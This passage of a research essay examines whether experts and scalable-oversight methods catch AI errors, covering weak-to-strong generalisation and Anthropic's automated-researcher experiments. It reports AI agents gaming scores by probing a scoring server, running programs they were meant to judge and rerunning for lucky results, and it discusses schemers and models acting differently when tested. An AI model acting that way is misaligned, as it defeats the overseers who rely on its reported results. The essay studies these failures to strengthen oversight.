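One unplanned error is more worrying than the planted ones. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA is copied during the first stage of division, when it is copied beforehand. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it. EduPanel flagged the mistake. Experts can detect this kind of error, since a biology teacher could have confirmed it in any textbook, but an expert in teaching may not know the subject being taught.

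### Scientists who didn't check the citations

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) used reviewers who knew their subject as well as anyone could. Ten scientists and engineers, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers, then read a small language model's answers and said aloud what was wrong with them.

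All ten experts noticed, without prompting, that the model had misinterpreted their work. But only one deliberately checked whether the citations were correct, although such models often invent parts of them. Others came across a false citation by chance, one of them because the model had got the expert's own name wrong. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the experts weren't familiar with this kind of mistake and found it tedious to check references in a session of limited length.

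This isn't a catch rate, because nobody had an independent list of all the errors in the answers. Citations can be looked up in a library, but the standard for the substance of the answers was the authors' own judgement. If one of them had misremembered a paper and approved an answer with the same mistake, the study would have recorded no error.

### Wrong proofs

Mathematicians can study a proof for as long as they like, and when an AI system writes a false one, the error is the system's own. An example is the sign error in one of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew. Somebody found the error within a day, and there is no record of how many mathematicians had read the argument and believed it. The case shows that an AI company can publish a false proof, but not that the proof would convince a specialist who studied it.

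Researchers could run a better test using statements that a proof assistant has shown to be false. They could keep the disproofs secret and ask an AI system to prove the statements. Every proof it produced would contain an error. They could then mix these with sound proofs of similar statements and give them all to specialists, without a time limit, to see how many of the flawed proofs they accept. This test would meet all four conditions if developers had trained the system on people's approval of its proofs.

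### Laypeople, and experts who do the persuading

Some recent studies of persuasion seem relevant but didn't test experts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed reasoning puzzles with a language model told to argue for a particular answer. A model that had always been wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time if nobody told them whether their answers were correct, and 21% of the time if they got feedback after each puzzle. But the participants had little knowledge with which to resist, since students working alone on these puzzles chose the right answer from two options only 47% of the time.

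Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose people who couldn't check an AI system's answers. High-school graduates judged its solutions to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58% when they read an argument for the answer, and 47% when they read arguments on both sides. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences could be due to chance.

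Jones and colleagues also cite Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), who found that AI could change people's political opinions at least as effectively as expert debaters. In that comparison, the experts did the persuading. A system that persuades the public better than a champion debater can still fail to convince an economist who has studied the policy for years.

### What might help experts resist

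In real work, an expert who doubts an answer can look something up, run a calculation, ask a colleague or come back to it the next day. After months with the same system, an expert may also learn where it tends to go wrong. Most experiments leave out some or all of this, so they may exaggerate the risk that persuasive wrong answers get past experts.

More time probably helps people catch persuasive wrong answers. In Wen and colleagues' passage experiments, the answer key came from people who had read the same passages without a time limit, so ordinary careful readers could find the right answers given enough time. But those readers hadn't first seen a persuasive argument for the wrong answer, so we can't tell from their success whether time is enough to undo a false impression.

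The evidence on tools is mixed. The doctors in Pakistan had their usual reference sources and the students could run the programs, yet both groups were often misled. A second opinion from other AI systems seems more promising. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

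The trial measured the quality of the doctors' reasoning, not how many errors they caught, but it is still the best evidence here that help makes experts better at resisting bad advice. However, this kind of help is well suited to planted errors, because the three models hadn't made those errors themselves and could rate them poorly. If all the models made the same error, the light would be green, and the doctors might trust the bad advice even more.

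Wen and colleagues tested an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at recognising bad outputs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. But it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model, whose misleading programs came from ordinary training, so a reviewer could not have relied on its success with the deliberate flaws.

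Asking colleagues to check a score too catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Suppose three reviewers have the catch and false-alarm rates from the EduPanel study, make their mistakes independently, and reject a score if any one of them flags it. Together they would catch 82% of the wrong scores and reject 27% of the sound ones. They would catch fewer wrong scores if they shared gaps in their knowledge, as the raters of the meiosis video did.

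The NASA study suggests that experts can learn what to look for. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked the ten experts to recheck the answers using a list of 34 questions based on known kinds of error. More of them then found false citations (eight according to the study's table, though the text names only five). Some of the improvement may have come from rereading, since nobody reread the answers without the list. The experts also found the list tiring. The clearest rise in an actual catch rate is still the one Saunders and colleagues found when reviewers could see a model's criticisms, but those reviewers weren't specialists.

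General warnings about AI don't seem to be enough. Every doctor in the 2025 trial had taken the 20-hour course, and many still followed bad advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

Long experience in the subject seems to protect people, as it did with the mammograms. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. This may be because specialists rely on the AI less, in which case its mistakes should also affect them less.

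### Errors that no study can include

None of these studies meets all four conditions:

| Study | Expert reviewers | Realistic time | Errors from training on approval | Answers known independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | No | No, 3 or 10 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Qazi and colleagues | Yes | Partly, about 12 minutes a case | No, planted | Yes |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Yes, with varied experience | Unclear | No, planted | Yes |
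| Dong and colleagues | In teaching, not in every subject | Unclear | No, planted | Partly |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Yes | Partly, two hours for twelve answers | Unclear | Only for citations |

Wen and colleagues studied errors that came from training on approval, but their reviewers were students. The medical researchers tested experts, but on errors the researchers had planted. Training on approval made errors harder for students to see, so it probably has some effect on experts too. That effect could be much smaller, and these studies don't measure it.

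Even in a study that met all four conditions, researchers could count the misled experts only if they knew the right answers from another source. They could therefore measure the danger only where that source had already stopped the regress.

Studies that use questions with known answers are informative about how reviewers behave, because a question with a secret answer key looks the same to reviewers as one that nobody can answer. But the studies include only some kinds of error. Wen and colleagues chose tasks that a computer could mark, and Dong and colleagues dropped planted errors that couldn't be verified from the video. These were sensible decisions, but they leave out errors that nobody, including the researchers, could have identified.

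Suppose that a study meets all four conditions and experts catch 90% of the errors in it. Suppose too that some fraction u of all the system's errors are ones that nobody can yet identify. The experts catch none of those, so if they do as well on the identifiable errors in general as they did in the study:

overall catch rate = 90% × (1 − u)

The overall rate is 90% if u is zero, 45% if u is a half, and 9% if u is nine tenths. The study would produce the same result in all three cases.

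Researchers can sometimes learn that u was above zero in the past by applying a new kind of check to work that experts had already approved, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. The new check may also miss errors, so the number it finds is a minimum.

As with planted flaws, a bad result would therefore be more informative than a good one. If experts with enough time and good tools accept many wrong answers in a study, persuasive errors do get past experts. But if they catch nearly all of them, that doesn't show they would do as well on tasks with no answer key, where errors may be harder to see.

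## Whether results on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones

Testers have no answer key for the tasks that worry them most, so they have to extrapolate from tasks that have one. Carlsmith describes a way to test this kind of extrapolation. Suppose people can check an AI system's answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They train the system only on level 1 problems, then grade its answers at level 2. If it does well on these harder problems, they have some evidence that it will also do well at level 3.

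Training the system on both levels would probably make it better at physics, but the testers would then have no harder problems left to test it on.

### What has to stay the same from one level to the next

In an invented example, a system gets 2% of problems wrong at level 1 and 4% at level 2. If its error rate rises by 2 percentage points per level, it will be 6% at level 3 and 12% at level 6. If the rate doubles with each level, it will be 8% at level 3 and 64% at level 6. The results from levels 1 and 2 fit both patterns, but the predictions differ by 2 percentage points at level 3 and by 52 at level 6.

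Extrapolating even one level up is safe only if errors have the same causes at each level. If the system's mistakes at levels 1 and 2 are algebra errors, but level 3 problems require choosing between rival theories, a low rate of algebra errors is weak evidence of how the system will perform at level 3.

What the system learnt from its training also matters. A system that has learnt to give true answers and one that has learnt to give answers experts approve will behave alike on level 1 problems, because experts can judge those, and also on level 2 problems. They will differ only at level 3, where the experts are sometimes wrong. Testers can't tell the two systems apart no matter how many level 2 problems they mark, because the marks are correct.

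For results to carry over, accuracy must also not change suddenly from one level to the next. Suppose a system makes 11 independent attempts at a yes-or-no problem and gives the most common answer. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the final answer is right 75% of the time. If slightly harder problems reduce that chance to 40%, the final answer is right only 25% of the time. With 101 attempts, accuracy would fall from 98% to 2%. A gradual decline in the accuracy of each attempt can therefore cause a sudden drop in the accuracy of the final answer, once each attempt is more likely to be wrong than right.

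Finally, the system must not behave differently when it can tell that people can check its work. Carlsmith says that the rehearsal fails with schemers, and with any other system that successfully manipulates the evidence about how it will behave. Such a system could infer from a problem's difficulty whether anyone could mark the answer, so it wouldn't need to recognise a test.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

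Researchers can study what a system learns from a supervisor who is sometimes wrong if they know the right answers themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small language model standing in for the human supervisor and a large one for a future system more capable than people.

Researchers trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do without labeling errors.

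The large model might simply learn to copy the small one's mistakes. But it has already learnt a great deal from reading vast amounts of text, so perhaps the teacher only has to convey which task it should do. To measure how far this works, Burns and colleagues calculate the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

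Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, its student gets 75%, and a student trained on correct answers gets 90%. The performance gap recovered is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 0.5. It is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as a student trained on correct answers.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by changing the training to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. Students recovered much less when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, which matters because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. No method worked consistently on every kind of task. The research group EleutherAI later tested several modifications and found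 possible signs of consistent improvement only with a version of the confidence method.

The score doesn't show which mistakes remain. Suppose another student in the example gets 84% right, for a score of 0.8. Out of 100 yes-or-no questions, the teacher is wrong on 40 and the student on 16. If the student's 16 mistakes are all among the teacher's 40, the teacher agrees with all of them. The two disagree only on the other 24, where the student is right. A teacher reviewing this student's work would raise 24 false alarms and catch no errors. People who supervise a system more able than themselves could be in the same position. They would then do better to accept its answers without review, but they would have no way of knowing that.

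In this example, the student beats its teacher by exactly as much as the two disagree. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for one class of tasks and under certain assumptions, the student's advantage is at least as large as the disagreement. People can measure disagreement without an answer key, but they would struggle to check whether the assumptions hold without one, and a student might also disagree because it is wrong.

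Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, future systems will probably know in detail how people judge things, so they may easily learn people's mistakes, while today's large models may have no comparable knowledge of how small models go wrong. Second, the large models have read plenty of human work on the tasks in the experiment, which makes their ability easy to bring out, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work for a future system to read.

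They also describe a variant, easy-to-hard generalisation, in which the teacher's labels are reliable on easy examples and missing on hard ones. This variant is closer to Carlsmith's three levels. It avoids training the student on mistakes, but it also leaves hard problems out of the training.

### Agents that raised the score

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported an experiment in which nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve weak-to-strong training autonomously. Working in parallel, the agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The teacher and student were both small open models, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better.

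Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% of it in five days. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether two of the agents' methods worked on other tasks, in which the models judged solutions to mathematical and programming problems (Anthropic, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, the latter about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming, because it depended heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much weaker for programs.

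The programming result is also some evidence about harder problems, because the models trained on easy to medium problems and the test included problems rated from medium-hard to very hard. But the teacher's labels contained mistakes even on the easy problems, so this isn't a clean test of easy-to-hard generalisation. About half of the gap also remained.

An attempt at a larger scale was less successful. When the researchers applied one of the agents' ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls this idea the agents' most effective, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78, while another had scored 0.97. The researchers suspect that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too crude. One failed attempt doesn't show that such methods can't work on large models, but they report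 no others.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, an agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it set the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On programming, another agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the results. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries.

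The test sets for mathematics and programming included unfamiliar problems, partly so that methods that merely exploited quirks of the training data would fail. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that such methods did well on the unfamiliar problems too. This finding especially weakens the three-level inference, because these methods would have passed a rehearsal at level 2. For example, choosing the most common answer works as long as most attempts are right, but it would presumably stop working on problems hard enough that most attempts are wrong.

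### Failures that already have benchmarks

A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, came closer to ordinary safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each kind, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. A further benchmark was hidden from them.

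According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Methods the agents developed on small models still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, an AI auditor invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

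These results support extrapolation over short distances. Chen and colleagues also found that it requires a variety of benchmarks. When the agents worked on just one, their improvements didn't carry over to others.

The study also included 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures that people proposed methods for. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and each agent score was the best of about 150 attempts.

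Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks so that they could measure success without relying on fallible human judgement, citing Bowkis and colleagues' warning about hard-to-supervise tasks as a reason. This precaution is sensible, but it limits the conclusion because a failure gets a public benchmark only after somebody has recognised it and worked out how to detect it. The ten failures therefore could not include any that experts are unable to detect. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that new or rare failures may have no benchmark at all.

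The benchmarks also involve some judgement. Some use a language model to grade the answers, and in the audits of the small models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. If Claude models share a blind spot, the agents and the judge may both have it.

Side effects could also escape notice. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test of instruction following was so small that it could miss a drop of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but the fact that all ten scores fell suggests that the methods do impair instruction following.

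In another part of the study, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. This resembles the situation people expect to face with more capable systems. But the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of capabilities, and success again depended on what an automated audit could detect.

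A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. The 2.4% includes only what the monitor flagged, so it doesn't show how much cheating the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor missed little, because these agents still tend to write down their intention to cheat, but says that future models might not.

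### Oversight across wider gaps

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight, and fitted trends to the results.

They measured ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about 1 game in 11. Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability:

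| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further as the gap in ability widens. They are extrapolated from artificial games in which a model is told to win, so they don't estimate how often real oversight would fail, and they concern deliberate opposition more than honest mistakes. Still, with the same gap in ability, the success rate is more than five times as high in one game as in another, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about a different task, even when people can check both.

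These rates assume the best number of intermediate steps. In each step, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The plan in which each generation of AI agents assesses its successor has the same structure. Smaller gaps between systems make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chain succeeds only 35% of the time. For a 90% chance overall, each step needs a success rate of about 99%.

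### The proxy that nobody can validate

Bowkis and colleagues object that this kind of evidence is lacking for the tasks where people need it. They distinguish the true task, which people want an AI system to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to mark. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

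An agent that predicts those results well may have learnt a lot about what makes models behave as they do, which could help it design better experiments. But if the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, the agent has learnt to predict the results of bad tests. Testers would have to mark the agent's experimental designs to find out whether skill at the proxy carries over, and they chose the proxy because they couldn't mark those designs.

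The performance gap recovered has the same limitation. Researchers can't calculate it for a task whose answers nobody knows, because all three scores in the formula come from comparing answers with an answer key. One of the scores also requires a model trained on correct answers.

Some people hope that AI systems trained on more and more checkable tasks will become good at everything else. Models already write well, for instance, though nobody can specify exactly what good writing is. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers can train models directly on human judgements of it. Models' writing ability is therefore poor evidence that they will become good at tasks people can't supervise.

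Bowkis and colleagues suggest either developing a theory of generalisation that can predict whether skill at a proxy will carry over, or finding better ways to mark the true task, perhaps by breaking it into parts that people can judge. Researchers would still have to test the theory on tasks with known answers, but a theory that explains why skills carry over would justify extrapolating further than a trend line does. Breaking up the task may leave some parts that are still hard to judge, and people would have to combine the answers without treating related evidence as independent.

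The objection is correct about direct validation, but proxies may still be useful. Testers can try a proxy on hard tasks with known answers, as Bowkis and colleagues themselves recommend. If it works in many such cases, testers have some reason to rely on it in the next one. How strong that reason is depends on the conditions described earlier, above all on whether errors have the same causes in cases nobody can check.

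### Judging the process that produced an output

Carlsmith thinks people focus too much on outputs. A reader could judge a string theory textbook by trying to follow its claims, or by asking who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most people's confidence in textbooks comes from facts about the author and the review.

To trust an output, people often need evidence about its source as well as about the output itself. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. Detail and consistency are good evidence only if the suspect couldn't have invented such a story, and a superintelligent suspect could. A manager's review may catch an employee's accidental bugs but not bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. The review is good enough if the manager has separate reasons to think the employee wouldn't hide any.

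People can learn how an AI system produces its outputs by studying its behaviour in many situations or by examining its internals. This evidence is most valuable when experts miss most flaws, because a clean review then barely changes the probability that an output is flawed. Evidence about the process might reduce that probability from 10% to 1% before the review begins.

But people also have to validate their methods of judging the process. A tool for detecting a model's intentions has to be tested on cases where the answer is known, and researchers usually create those cases by giving a model bad intentions on purpose. The automatic detector that spotted a deliberately corrupted model's bad programs did no better than chance on a model that had learnt to mislead through ordinary training.

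Carlsmith suggests that with good enough tools, people could confirm that a system is trying its hardest to do what they want. This would rule out sabotage, but the system could still make the honest mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues describe, so confirming its intentions would only partly settle whether results on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones.

Carlsmith is also hopeful because the extrapolation may be shorter than people assume. He asks only whether people can evaluate alignment research as good as that of the best human experts, which he thinks is substantially easier than evaluating the work of a superintelligence.

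### Leike's case that alignment looks solvable

Jan Leike relies on the same shorter step in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, whose subtitle adds that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He writes that he was getting nervous in early 2025 because developers were giving models much more reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, and several of the resulting models cheated on tests or lied often.

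By the end of the year he was more optimistic than he had ever been. In automated audits, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved at about the same time. Simple measures were often enough. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at one group of harmful behaviours, audits found almost none of those behaviours in its next models.

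Models may behave well in an audit because they recognise it, which would break one of the conditions for extrapolating. Leike offers some evidence against this. Anthropic found that one dataset had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice that it was being tested, and removed the dataset. The final model noticed tests less often and also behaved better. If it had been behaving well only because it noticed tests, it should have behaved worse when it noticed fewer of them. The evidence is only suggestive, because other parts of the training may have changed too, and Leike thinks that awareness of tests has some effect.

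Leike says all this progress happened "on easy mode", while people could still read and understand what the models produced. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He calls this the hard problem and says it is unsolved. He also reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though it concentrated much of its research on them. He doesn't really know why.

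He is optimistic because he thinks people don't have to work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. They need to build an AI researcher they can trust that is as good as they are at alignment research. He expects them to understand its work, because it will be working at a human level in their own field. And if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, so could an AI researcher of equal ability.

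This is a good argument for taking small steps, but the regress affects it in two places. First, experts can understand a piece of research without seeing what is wrong with it, and those who understand one another's papers still disagree about whether particular criticisms are correct. If the AI researcher has learnt from human approval, its mistakes may be among those its human colleagues overlook. Second, the AI researcher, like people, will have no answer key when it evaluates systems more able than itself, though it may work much faster than they do.

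Leike answers part of this by pointing to areas of alignment research where people can measure progress, for example by the performance gap recovered. Three months later, agents improved that score, but a higher score may not mean better supervision of systems whose work nobody can check.

Other people accept Leike's evidence about current models but draw a less hopeful conclusion. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, takes the position in its title even though it calls most current models "pretty well aligned." *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise says that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. These writers mostly agree about the tasks that people can check but disagree about how much those tasks reveal about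 the ones they can't.

### What would strengthen or break the extrapolation

The most useful evidence would come from written predictions. Before experts mark a system's answers at a new level of difficulty, researchers could record the error rate and the kinds of error they expect. A correct prediction would show that they understand how the errors change with difficulty, which a good score alone would not.

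Several correct predictions in a row would be better, but there are few levels to test. If predictions succeed at five levels, the chance of failure at each new level could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After ten levels, it could still be as high as 26%. These calculations treat the levels as random samples, but the level that matters is always harder than the ones already tested. To be more confident, researchers would need evidence about causes, for example that a model uses the same internal steps on easy and hard problems.

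Researchers could also keep a system's answers to problems that nobody can yet check, and mark them when better checking methods arrive. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath is one example of such a method. The system would find it hard to anticipate this test, because nobody could have told it which problems would later become checkable. If its error rate on these problems matched what researchers had predicted from easier work, that would be the closest available substitute for marking level 3 directly.

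For weak-to-strong training, it would be encouraging if a method chosen in advance kept recovering about the same share of the performance gap while the student became more capable relative to its teacher. Researchers should also record what proportion of the student's remaining errors the teacher shares. If that proportion rises as the gap widens, supervision is becoming less useful even if the share recovered holds steady.

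Some findings would count heavily against extrapolating. One is an abrupt rise in errors at a level where the trend predicted a gradual one. Another is a method that succeeds on every checkable task because of a shortcut, as some of the agents' methods did. The most serious would be that a system does careful work when people can mark the answers and worse work when it predicts they can't. Its results on checkable tasks would then not be evidence about the others, however many tasks the testers had marked.

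As with any delayed outcome, developers may have replaced the system before people can mark the stored answers. Researchers would then learn whether their method of extrapolation worked for the old system, but would still have to judge whether it works for the current one.
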